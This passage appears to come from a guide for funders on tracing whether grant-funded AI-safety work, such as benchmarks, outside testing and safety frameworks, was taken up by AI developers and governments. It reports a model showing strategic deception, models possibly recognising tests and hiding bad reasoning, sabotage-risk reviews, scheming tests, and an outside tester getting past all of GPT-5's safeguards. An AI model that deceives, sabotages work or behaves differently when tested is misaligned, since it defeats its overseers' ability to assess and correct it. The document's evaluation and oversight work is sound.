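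The formal category in Google's safety framework fits the funder's account a little better, because it came later. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new version of the framework added "harmful manipulation" as a risk. Google announced that version on 22 September 2025 in Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), about a month after FAR.AI's blog post. The timing is only weak evidence of influence, because Google had been working on the subject since at least 2024 and a month is a short time to add a risk domain to a company-wide policy.

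Google's manipulation tests also differ from FAR.AI's in that they measure how well a model can change people's minds about matters such as investments and dietary supplements. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says in a footnote that Google tests safeguards on topics such as terrorism and child safety separately. Any influence from FAR.AI is more likely to show up in that separate work, so an evaluator should ask the people who handle Gemini's safeguards about it, rather than the researchers behind the manipulation study.

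OpenAI and Anthropic may be stronger examples of FAR.AI's influence than Google, though their improvement may have had other causes. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI says that it disclosed the results to both companies too. Their improvement lasted: their later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, made almost no attempts on the extreme topics in the 2026 follow-up. But two OpenAI models in the original study, o3 and o4-mini, already refused nearly all such requests, which suggests that OpenAI had ways of preventing this behaviour before anyone sent it the results.

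### SAE Lens and Neuronpedia

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. One of their common tools is the sparse autoencoder, a separate, smaller network that splits a model's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. SAE Lens is a software library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, and Neuronpedia is an open-source platform where researchers can explore the features.

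Manifund made two small grants in July 2023. It gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been researching independently for six months and used the money to continue for another six. It gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which was then a game with no other funding. Bloom and Neuronpedia later collaborated. Manifund reports that Bloom released SAE Lens and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's openly available Gemma models. It also reports that DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia.

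Manifund made these claims in an appeal for donations, as examples of its most successful grants, so an evaluator should look for confirmation. The Gemma Scope claim is easy to check because it names a public release. If Google's paper or code credits Bloom or SAE Lens, the work was at least tried in research. The Neuronpedia claim names two companies but no team, date or purpose, so it could mean that both companies publish their results through the platform, or that a few of their researchers look things up on it.

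Neither claim covers whether anyone used the tools to make a decision about a model. Gemma Scope is for open models that outside researchers can study, and a company can support that kind of research for years without involving the people who approve releases. To show that a tool was used in a decision, an evaluator would need evidence that a company examined a new model with it before release and that a bad result could have delayed the release.

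Interpretability in general has come closer to that point. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic drew on "interpretability investigations", among other evidence, when it assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. It's unclear from that phrase whose software Anthropic used. Anthropic could have written its own tools or, because Neuronpedia is open source, run a private copy that outsiders would never see. The quickest way to find out is to ask someone on Anthropic's interpretability team whether they used Neuronpedia, or code from it, in that assessment. Without an answer, a funder can claim only that Neuronpedia has been used in research.

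### Apollo, METR and other outside testers

Outside testing differs from the other cases because the developer has to cooperate. A company can install a library without telling anyone, but a tester can examine an unreleased model only if the developer grants access. An invitation to test therefore proves that the developer used the grantee's expertise at least once, though not that it took the findings into account.

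By 2026, outside organisations were testing models for several of the largest AI developers and reviewing internal risk reports. A 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, was titled *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, but that no longer describes the largest developers. Evidence that outside testing and review change releases is much harder to find.

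Apollo Research received $335,000 from Manifund between August and December 2023, on top of about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and another funder. Manifund says that Apollo has since built the first empirical tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Work with two developers is good evidence of demand for Apollo's tests. But Manifund does not say which versions Apollo tested, how much time it had, or what either company did with the results.

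Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro gives more detail about the process but does not name the outside testers. They examined the model for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, radicalisation, sabotage of AI research and deception. Google DeepMind chose the testers and let them choose their own methods. The testers worked on an earlier version of the model, which Google describes as similar to the final one, and their findings "informed" Google's decision about whether the model had reached a dangerous threshold.

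One of those findings was that the model showed a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's own experts reviewed this and concluded that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was too poor at acting stealthily and at understanding its own situation. Google released the model and wrote that the outside evaluations had confirmed the effectiveness of its approach. It reports no new safeguard or delay as a result of them. The deception tests resemble the kind Apollo specialises in, but the testers are not named, so a funder of Apollo could not count this as uptake.

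The other testers' results on radicalisation show that access to a model is not enough to establish its risks. They sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy, and reported few overtly harmful responses. FAR.AI tested the public model a few months later and found that it would argue for almost anything. Both results may be accurate, because the model's responses depend heavily on how the tester words the prompts, but a developer that relied on only one of them would have had a poor idea of the risk.

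At Anthropic, by contrast, METR reviewed the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people give it. METR did not test the model specifically for this review, but drew partly on measurements it had already made. Anthropic showed METR the five passages it had removed from the public version, shared a draft of its own internal review, answered more than two dozen questions and disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems. METR had earlier reviewed a pilot report of the same kind.

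METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed with some of the reasoning because the model might recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual, which would weaken much of Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees.

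The review cannot have affected the original release, because the model had already been public for weeks. METR counted the lack of a major incident in those weeks as a reason for confidence. The review records more influence by Anthropic on METR than the reverse. In several places, METR dropped an objection, or treated it as less serious, after Anthropic sent more information. But METR also recommended deeper work on whether the model recognises tests and whether it can hide bad reasoning. An evaluator can check whether Anthropic's next reports contain that work and credit METR. If they do, the review will have changed how the company assesses its models.

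FAR.AI gives the clearest account of a safeguard changing before a release. It reports in its newsletter that it tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and got past all the safeguards that operate while the model is in use, and that OpenAI mitigated the weakness before deployment. This is still the grantee's word, but it is much stronger evidence than the claim on the staff page because it specifies the model, the problem and the timing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is the obvious place to check FAR.AI's account. If the account is accurate, it shows the highest level of uptake, because OpenAI changed a safeguard in response to an outside tester's finding.

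Cases like this may be rare, or they may be hard to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers give deeper access, it is usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the tester may publish. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo, who would gain from more demand for outside testing but also know these contracts first-hand. A developer that can block publication can hide both a bad result and its response to it, so a grantee's testing may have changed a release without the grantee being able to tell its funder.

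When making a grant, a funder can ask the tester to negotiate permission to disclose which version it tested, how long before release it tested it, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. Even a yes or no to the last question would be more informative than most of what testers can say now.

Newer testing arrangements may make results more trustworthy without making them more influential. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside secure hardware. AVERI never saw the model's internal numbers, and Google could not see the test questions while the model was answering them. Google therefore could not tune the model to the questions in advance, which removes one reason to doubt a good score. But Google had offered the model to the public since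 June 2025, more than a year before AVERI published its report, so the test came too late to affect the model's release.

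## Reading system cards and safety frameworks for funded work

System cards and safety frameworks are the easiest place to check many grants at once, because they are public and searchable. Most of the work is clerical. The evaluator gathers the documents, searches them for funded work and records what the developer did with each item mentioned.

### Collecting the documents

The evaluator should save every version of each document, because developers revise them after publication. On 11 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to note that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had contributed to one of the biology tests. A funder of CAIS that had searched only the original card would have missed this contribution. OpenAI (2026) revised its card for GPT-6 Astra at least twice in September 2026, once to add results from updated tests.

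A developer that hasn't published a system card or safety framework may still have used funded work. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a system card, although a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release. The evaluator should record such a case as "no document" rather than "no uptake".

Search terms should include grantees' names, the titles of their papers, and the names of their tests and the tests' parts, along with variant spellings. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses both "CyBench" and "Cybench". It also gives scores for three parts of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench under the parts' own names, so "LAB-Bench" appears only in the references.

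Names of testing organisations are less reliable search terms. Apollo Research has its own section in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, so a search for its name finds it. xAI also had outsiders audit Grok 4.20 for deceptive and scheming behaviour but does not name them, and Google does not name the outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro.

### Coding each mention

The evaluator then gives each mention one of four codes, choosing the highest that the developer's own words support.

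| Code | What the developer did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background reference | Cited the work to support a statement | xAI cites a paper on AI and biological weapons when it explains why it puts biology first |
| Test run | Ran the test and reported the result | Anthropic reports a score for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a hacking benchmark |
| Threshold informed | Used the result to judge how dangerous the model is, or whether it has crossed a threshold | xAI gives its Cybench score as the reason for judging that Grok 4.20 adds little cyber risk |
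| Decision changed | Stated that it changed a safeguard, a release or its testing because of the result | A developer adds a filter "in response to" a score |

A background reference shows only that someone noticed the work, and a single test run that someone tried it. To establish routine use, the evaluator has to compare the cards for several models. For the top code, the evaluator can search for phrases such as "in response to", "accordingly" and "therefore", which developers use when they give reasons.

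Coders should copy both the exact sentence and the score, because the two can be inconsistent. xAI writes that Grok 4.20 did worse than people on a test about cloning genes, but in its own table the model scored 67% and the human baseline was 60%.

Two people should code the same sample of mentions without seeing each other's answers, because coders may disagree. In the first row of the table, for example, one coder might call the biology paper a background reference, while another might decide it influenced which tests xAI chose to run.

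Simple percentage agreement is misleading when most mentions get the same code. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each label the same 50 mentions, calling 45 of them background references and 5 something more, and they disagree about 6. They agree on 88% of the mentions, but random labels in the same proportions would produce disagreement on only 18.2%, so alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.182, or about 0.34. The coders agree on only 2 of the 8 mentions that either of them labeled as more than background. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change, cites an alpha of 0.667 as the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Coders who fall short should rewrite the definitions and try again.

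It also helps to count how often a developer cites outside work. Of the 16 works in xAI's list of references, one is xAI's own, five come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and ten come from elsewhere. Eight of those ten describe benchmarks that xAI ran. A grantee who builds a test therefore has a fair chance of appearing in a card like this one, much better than that of a grantee who writes about policy. If a policy paper is missing, readers can conclude almost nothing about whether anyone at xAI read it.

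### Cybench

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises that Zhang, Perry and colleagues published in 2024. They come from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants attack deliberately vulnerable software or break codes to find a hidden piece of text. Coefficient Giving writes in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it supported Percy Liang at Stanford University to create the benchmark. It calls Cybench "a key fixture in pre-deployment evaluations" but does not give the amount of the grant.

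The claim holds for at least two developers. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives scores for three Claude models, and *Section 3*, a set of notes on the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, adds a fourth. xAI gives scores for two models.

| Model | Cybench score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | Anthropic |
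| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | *Section 3* |
| Grok 4 | 43% | xAI |
| Grok 4.20 | 53% | xAI |

The Claude scores are average success rates on a single attempt. Given 30 attempts at each exercise, Opus 4.6 solved every one that Anthropic ran. Anthropic left out 3 of the 40 exercises for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Mythos Preview, mainly because of infrastructure problems. xAI counted an exercise as solved only if the model completed the whole exercise without hints. The companies may also have given their models different tools, so it is safer to compare models from the same developer than models from different developers.

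In February 2026, about 18 months after the Cybench paper came out, Anthropic wrote that it considered the benchmark "saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from later that month, repeats a broader warning that the company could no longer use its current cyber benchmarks to track progress. Anthropic still ran Cybench on Mythos Preview. By September 2026, the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 highlighted four other cyber tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

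It is much harder to show that a Cybench score ever changed a decision. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the company's safety framework had no cyber capability threshold at any level, so no Cybench score could have triggered a required safeguard. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains why developers find such thresholds hard to set. New vulnerabilities keep appearing as old ones are patched, skills that look advanced today may soon be common, and attackers and defenders can use the same skills.

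Anthropic added safeguards against cyber misuse when it released Opus 4.6, including faster detection. It based them on its evaluations, internal testing and intelligence about real attackers, and stressed how useful the model had become for finding vulnerabilities at scale. Cybench was a minor part of the evaluations. Anthropic used it for general coverage and treated its own simulated network attacks as the key indicators of catastrophic risk. Anthropic would probably have added the same safeguards without Cybench.

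The high scores may have had more effect on Anthropic's testing. When it warned about saturation, the company said it was prioritising investment in harder evaluations. Cybench was one of several tests that had become too easy, so its makers could claim only a small share of the credit for that decision.

xAI relied on Cybench more heavily. It wrote that Grok 4.20 "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on the benchmark, and that it therefore did not believe that the model substantially increased cybersecurity risk. It gave no other reason, although its table also shows a rise from 79% to 91% on a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. This deserves the code "threshold informed". But the result was that xAI left things as they were, and it might have done so without the test. The reasoning is also weak, because any developer could use it to clear a model that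 is less capable than its strongest competitor's.

A cyber result clearly changed a decision at OpenAI, but OpenAI credits its own tests. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released the model a few weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical threshold and wrote that it had "accordingly" strengthened its protections. According to R&D World, one of OpenAI's comparisons between Astra and other models came from an unpublished internal benchmark. If other developers work the same way, their most important decisions will often depend on tests that outsiders cannot see, and they will seldom credit a public benchmark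 for those decisions.

### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a set of multiple-choice questions that measure a model's hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Dan Hendrycks, one of Manifund's regrantors, gave the project $190,000 in January 2024. A PhD student and an undergraduate used the money to pay consultants to develop a dataset of 3,600 questions.

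Manifund claims less for WMDP than Coefficient does for Cybench. It calls WMDP the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in research on "unlearning", which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. That claim is about academic use, and company documents suggest that Manifund is right not to claim more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) lists ten kinds of biology test that Anthropic ran on Claude 4 Opus, and WMDP is not among them. The November edition does include a developer that used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions.

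xAI used all three parts of WMDP on Grok 4.20, and its card contains a stronger statement about the effect of the results than any of the cards discussed above contains for Cybench. The model answered 91% of the biology questions and 90% of the chemistry questions correctly, against human baselines of 61% and 43%. After describing its biology and chemistry results, xAI wrote that it had added filters on users' requests "in response to these results". It ran several biology tests, but WMDP was the only chemistry test in the card. Read literally, the sentence means that a Manifund grant led to a safeguard against chemical weapons.

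The dates make that reading doubtful. Zhu notes that xAI's safety framework of August 2025 already referred to the topics of a biological-weapons filter, eight months before the Grok 4.20 card. xAI may have been thinking of earlier results, since Grok 4 had already scored 87% on the biology questions and 83% on the chemistry questions. It may also have copied the sentence from an earlier card. An evaluator could check xAI's older cards to see when the sentence first appeared and which tests it referred to at that point. Until then, the fairest code for WMDP at xAI is "threshold informed", with a note that it may deserve a higher one.

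### Why citations mislead in both directions

Economists have long used citations between patents to trace how knowledge spreads. To test this method, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, surveyed inventors about two earlier patents that their own patents had cited and a similar, uncited one. The inventors were more likely to have learned something from the cited patents than from the uncited one, but roughly half of the citations reflected no apparent flow of knowledge. One reason is that lawyers and patent examiners add references to work the inventor has never seen.

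Citations between patents are useful for comparing large groups, such as industries or regions, but are weak evidence about any single pair of inventions. The same is probably true of citations in system cards. No examiner adds references to a system card, but a colleague may suggest one just before publication, or the team may cite a paper to show that it knows the literature. A funder with 200 grants can learn something by comparing how often developers cite its benchmarks and its policy papers. To assess a single grant, the funder needs to read the sentence around the citation.

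Developers also use work that they don't cite. A developer may use outside testers without naming them, as xAI did, or learn an idea in conversation. It may also cite the company that popularised a method instead of the group that invented it. xAI built its tool for auditing Grok 4.20's behaviour on Anthropic's Petri 2.0. If part of Petri's design came from a grantee's paper, xAI's card would not show it.

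Developers are especially likely to cite a company's work if company research is better known. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. The companies' papers had about 78 citations each, against 22 for the universities'. The comparison covers how often others cite company research, not whom the companies cite, and it leaves out system cards. Still, when a company and a university group have published similar ideas, a developer's staff are probably more likely to know the company's version.

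There is less evidence that company research ignores outsiders. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. In industry-funded papers, the share of citations going to other industry-funded papers was only about 2 percentage points above the average. They describe this as "greater insularity" in the full title but call the effect moderate, and they found that papers with public or nonprofit funding, and papers with no declared funding, favoured their own kind more strongly. Their data end in 2022 and cover papers that acknowledge industry money, which differ from papers by company staff and even more from system cards. Still, from these data, an evaluator has no reason to assume that a developer would leave out a grantee simply for being an outsider.

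### Framework changes that developers do not announce

Another difficulty is that a developer can adopt research in one version of its safety framework and drop it in the next. MASK is a public test of whether a model will lie when it has a reason to. Zhu quotes xAI's framework of December 2025, which allowed the release of a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the MASK cases. Probably few outside tests have had such a formal role at a frontier developer. In April 2026, xAI reported that Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases, down from 43% for Grok 4. But in its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI replaced the number with a general criterion of acceptable risk, and it published no account of the revision. An evaluator who read only the newest framework would not learn that xAI had made MASK a condition for release.

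Zhu measured how common unannounced changes are. The study covers every public version Zhu could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, along with anything the developers published to explain their revisions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the developer. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn about the change.

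If the explanation identified the change and its direction, Zhu called the change announced. If it mentioned the kind of commitment but not what had happened to it, the change was partially announced, and otherwise it was silent. Eight of the twelve pairs came with an explanation. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced, which gives two rates:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

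lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

Even on the lenient count, the developer's explanation omitted nearly a third of the changes. Both rates depend on how finely one divides a document into commitments. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the strict count, 70% of these changes were silent, against 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient count, the figures are 33% and 30%. Only the strict count treats a change as silent when the developer mentioned the commitment without making clear what had happened to it, which was the case for 37% of these changes and 22% of the strengthening ones. Developers therefore seem quieter about bad news mainly when these partially announced changes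 are counted as silent.

Zhu was the only human coder, and the others were versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. Two of the Claude models reached an alpha of only about 0.6 against the final codes when classifying changes as announced, partially announced or silent. Their agreement with those codes was much higher on whether a change was material and whether it strengthened or weakened a commitment. The finding that many changes were unannounced is therefore well supported, but the exact rates are not well supported.

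Some of these changes affect funded work. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access for model releases. The second version has only an optional clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes omits this one. A funder of outside testers could reasonably have counted the original promise as a sign of uptake. That funder would now need the old document to show that the promise existed and that OpenAI weakened it.

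Version numbers are not enough to identify a document either. Zhu found nine cases where a developer had replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but one narrowed the scope of Meta's framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. In August 2025, xAI deleted "AISI" from a list of organisations with which it had identified topics for its biological-weapons filter. The two files are dated two days apart, and anyone tracing the influence of government institutes would reach different conclusions depending on which one they read. Google DeepMind lists four dated versions of its framework on its website, but Zhu found two more files that Google had published as version 2.0.

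An evaluator therefore has to compare the documents directly, which requires saved copies, starting with a baseline from the time of the grant. Each copy should have a download date and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the contents change. Waiting to save copies is risky because earlier versions can become unavailable. Zhu had to get 14 files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three versions at all, and Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of a related compliance document from the site that hosts it. Zhu's public collection is a good starting point for frameworks, but it leaves out system cards, so funders will have to archive those themselves.

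## Finding funded work in government testing, law and standards

Governments publish more records than companies do. Agencies release test reports, draft guidance and contract notices, and legislatures keep successive versions of a bill. An evaluator can therefore often check a funder's claim about a government against the government's own publications. Many of these claims use the word "adopted", which can mean that an agency ran a test twice, recommended it to others or paid someone to build it.

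### LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench is a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, such as how to manipulate a DNA sequence or what went wrong in a laboratory protocol. Coefficient Giving, which supported it, lists LAB-Bench and Cybench among the benchmarks "adopted by national AI safety institutes", and writes that evaluators use LAB-Bench to test models for biological risks before release.

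Government reports confirm that one institute, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), used LAB-Bench. In late 2024, US AISI, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested two unreleased models jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI. One report covers Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and another covers OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). US AISI ran LAB-Bench on both models, using five of the eight question sets in its main experiments and the other three only to replicate results from the original LAB-Bench paper.

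US AISI also explained why it chose this benchmark. Models already matched experts on many tests of textbook knowledge, so a slightly higher score on one of those would have revealed little. LAB-Bench tests practical tasks and already had scores from PhD-level biologists for comparison. A funder who wants governments to use a benchmark could therefore pay for a human baseline.

The institute did more than download the dataset and report a score. It gave the models biology software for the two question sets where the human experts had been allowed tools, and read through trial runs to fix common errors. For o1, it rewrote 200 of the DNA and protein questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking one. Most models did worse on the rewritten questions, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated their scores.

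There is less evidence for Coefficient's claim that "institutes", plural, used these benchmarks. UK AISI withheld its biology findings in both reports, so readers cannot tell whether it ran LAB-Bench. For the hacking tests, UK AISI used its own set of 47 tasks, and only US AISI ran Cybench.

The phrase "to test for biological risks" also overstates what LAB-Bench measures. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, LAB-Bench was not designed to measure dangerous capabilities. For example, in one of its question sets, models must find errors that the question writers put into public protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. US AISI acknowledged that its tests left out unequivocally risky activities, and that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities in biology would translate into real-world risk.

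Neither report links a LAB-Bench score to a decision. The institutes shared initial findings with each developer before release, but warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or ready to release. Coefficient can fairly claim that a US government institute used LAB-Bench on two models from different developers in late 2024. To claim that governments still use it, Coefficient would need a later report.

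### The EvalEval schema

The EvalEval Coalition is a group of researchers who want AI test results to be easier to compare. It created Every Eval Ever, a schema, or standard format, for recording results. Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 in the first half of 2026 for a public dashboard, and wrote that "CAISI has adopted the schema".

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a common format for test results would be useful. Different groups had reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model on the same benchmark because their testing software differed. A record in the new format lists who ran the test, the model, the settings and how the score was calculated. It can also include the model's answer to each question. Contributors may leave fields blank, because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results.

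*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one of the details needed to repeat the test. A government institute has an obvious use for this research.

The coalition itself makes weaker claims about CAISI than the funder does. Reuel and colleagues, writing about the dashboard that draws on the schema, mention "ongoing engagement" with CAISI, UK AISI and other institutes. The main text of Batzner and colleagues' paper does not mention CAISI as a user. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* doesn't either, although IBM helped to lead the project and the article says the format's usefulness will depend on wider adoption. The coalition's website, *Evaluation Cards*, invites policymakers to consult and cite its work and to explain what evidence they need.

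A project that depends on adoption has a strong reason to advertise a US government agency as a user, so the lack of any such announcement counts against the claim. It does not refute the claim, because CAISI may use the format internally or may have agreed to use it after the coalition wrote its papers.

"Adopted" could mean that CAISI stores all its results in the format, has converted one batch as a trial, or plans to recommend the format to others. The coalition's public database offers a partial check, because each record identifies who produced the result. But the evaluator should also find out who submitted it. The coalition provides software that converts logs from Inspect, a testing framework that UK AISI built and US AISI used in 2024. Anyone who has such logs could therefore add them without CAISI's help.

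Official guidance is another place to look for uptake. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance for benchmark testing from CAISI, which is part of NIST. If the final version recommends the schema, that would be a stronger result than internal use, because other testers would see it. Until such evidence appears, the safest wording is "CAISI has talked to the coalition". Founders Pledge may well know more, and could settle the matter by naming the CAISI team and saying what it does with the format.

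### Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office

The third claim concerns work in progress. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 to fund tests for what the funder calls the EU AI Office's "consortium on manipulation". It also gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force to run manipulation evaluations for the Office. Both grants were meant to help the Office prepare for August 2026, when its enforcement powers were due to begin.

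Founders Pledge says that two grantees are building something for the EU AI Office, but does not say that the Office has adopted anything. Because it names a user, this claim is more specific than most claims about governments. It is still unclear how firmly the Office has committed itself. "For the EU AI Office" could describe a paid contract, a place in a consortium that holds one, or an offer of help that the Office has only welcomed.

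A contract would be fairly easy to confirm. The European Commission, which includes the Office, publishes award notices for its larger contracts that list the winner and value. A subcontractor may not appear in the notice, so the evaluator should ask FAR.AI and Apart for the agreement or a letter from the Office. If the Commission is already paying for the tests, the funder should be able to explain what its own money adds.

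The Office probably wants such tests. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, and the AI Act lets the Office evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. The clearest sign of uptake would be a formal evaluation in which the Office ran one of the grantees' tests. Outsiders might never learn of it, because the Office has reason to keep test questions secret from the developers it regulates.

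| Funder's claim | What "adopted" means here | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| National institutes adopted LAB-Bench | An institute ran it on unreleased models | US AISI did so on two models in 2024 |
| CAISI adopted the EvalEval schema | Unclear: internal use, a trial or a recommendation | Contact between CAISI and the coalition |
| FAR.AI and Apart build tests for the EU AI Office | Nothing yet: the tests are meant for the Office | Funded work with a named user, on the funder's word |

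### How the safety framework became law

Funded work is harder to trace in laws than in tests, because an idea can pass through many documents before it reaches a statute. The published safety framework, for example, went from a nonprofit's proposal to a legal requirement in two American states in less than three years.

The nonprofit, ARC Evals (which renamed itself METR in late 2023), published a proposal for "responsible scaling policies" on 26 September 2023. Under the proposal, a developer would stop deploying or scaling up its models if their capabilities outgrew its protections. Later frameworks used the same if-then form.

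Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy a week before ARC Evals published the broader framework. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework and said it had inspired the company's approach, so the idea had evidently reached Anthropic before ARC Evals published it. This is close to the strongest evidence of uptake available, because Anthropic volunteered it and named the source.

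Other groups had similar ideas to ARC Evals. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors from several companies and research groups argued that tests for dangerous capabilities should inform decisions about training and releasing models. The UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November, and included "responsible capability scaling" in its list of good practices. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

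Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments had organised. The companies promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds. The text has the same structure as METR's proposal but cites no research. Several companies already had their own frameworks by then, so the officials who drafted the text could have worked entirely from those.

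The commitments were voluntary, but the EU's AI Act made it a legal duty to assess and reduce the most serious risks from general-purpose models. The Code of Practice of July 2025 describes in detail how developers can meet that duty. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a "Safety and Security Framework", define levels of risk in advance and give the AI Office access to the document. Signing is optional, but it is the most straightforward way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 participants, so it is hard to isolate any one organisation's contribution.

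California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification, which addresses the problem of silent revision. As background to the requirement, the law's opening findings describe published frameworks as something major developers had already established voluntarily. The findings also refer to a working group of experts that Newsom had convened, but they do not mention METR.

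New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

| Document | Date | Connection to METR's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Anthropic credits ARC Evals by name |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | Similar structure, no research cited |
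| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | July 2025 | Similar structure, many contributors |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Cites companies' existing practice, which METR had helped to shape |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Resembles SB 53 |

Only the first row is direct evidence. The rest depends on three steps: METR influenced Anthropic, Anthropic and others made frameworks a normal practice, and legislators turned that practice into a legal duty. Each step is plausible, and the text of SB 53 supports the last. A funder of METR could reasonably say that its grantee contributed to the content of that law, but it should be more careful about counting the laws separately. If New York drew on California's text, the two statutes are closer to one case of uptake than to two.

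### The work of getting a bill passed

The origin of a requirement does not explain why a legislature enacted it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to make safety plans compulsory in an earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill went further, for instance by exposing developers to liability for serious harm. It passed the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then convened the working group.

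Wiener's first version of SB 53, introduced in early 2025, protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but did not require safety frameworks. The working group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers. In July, Wiener amended the bill to require safety frameworks.

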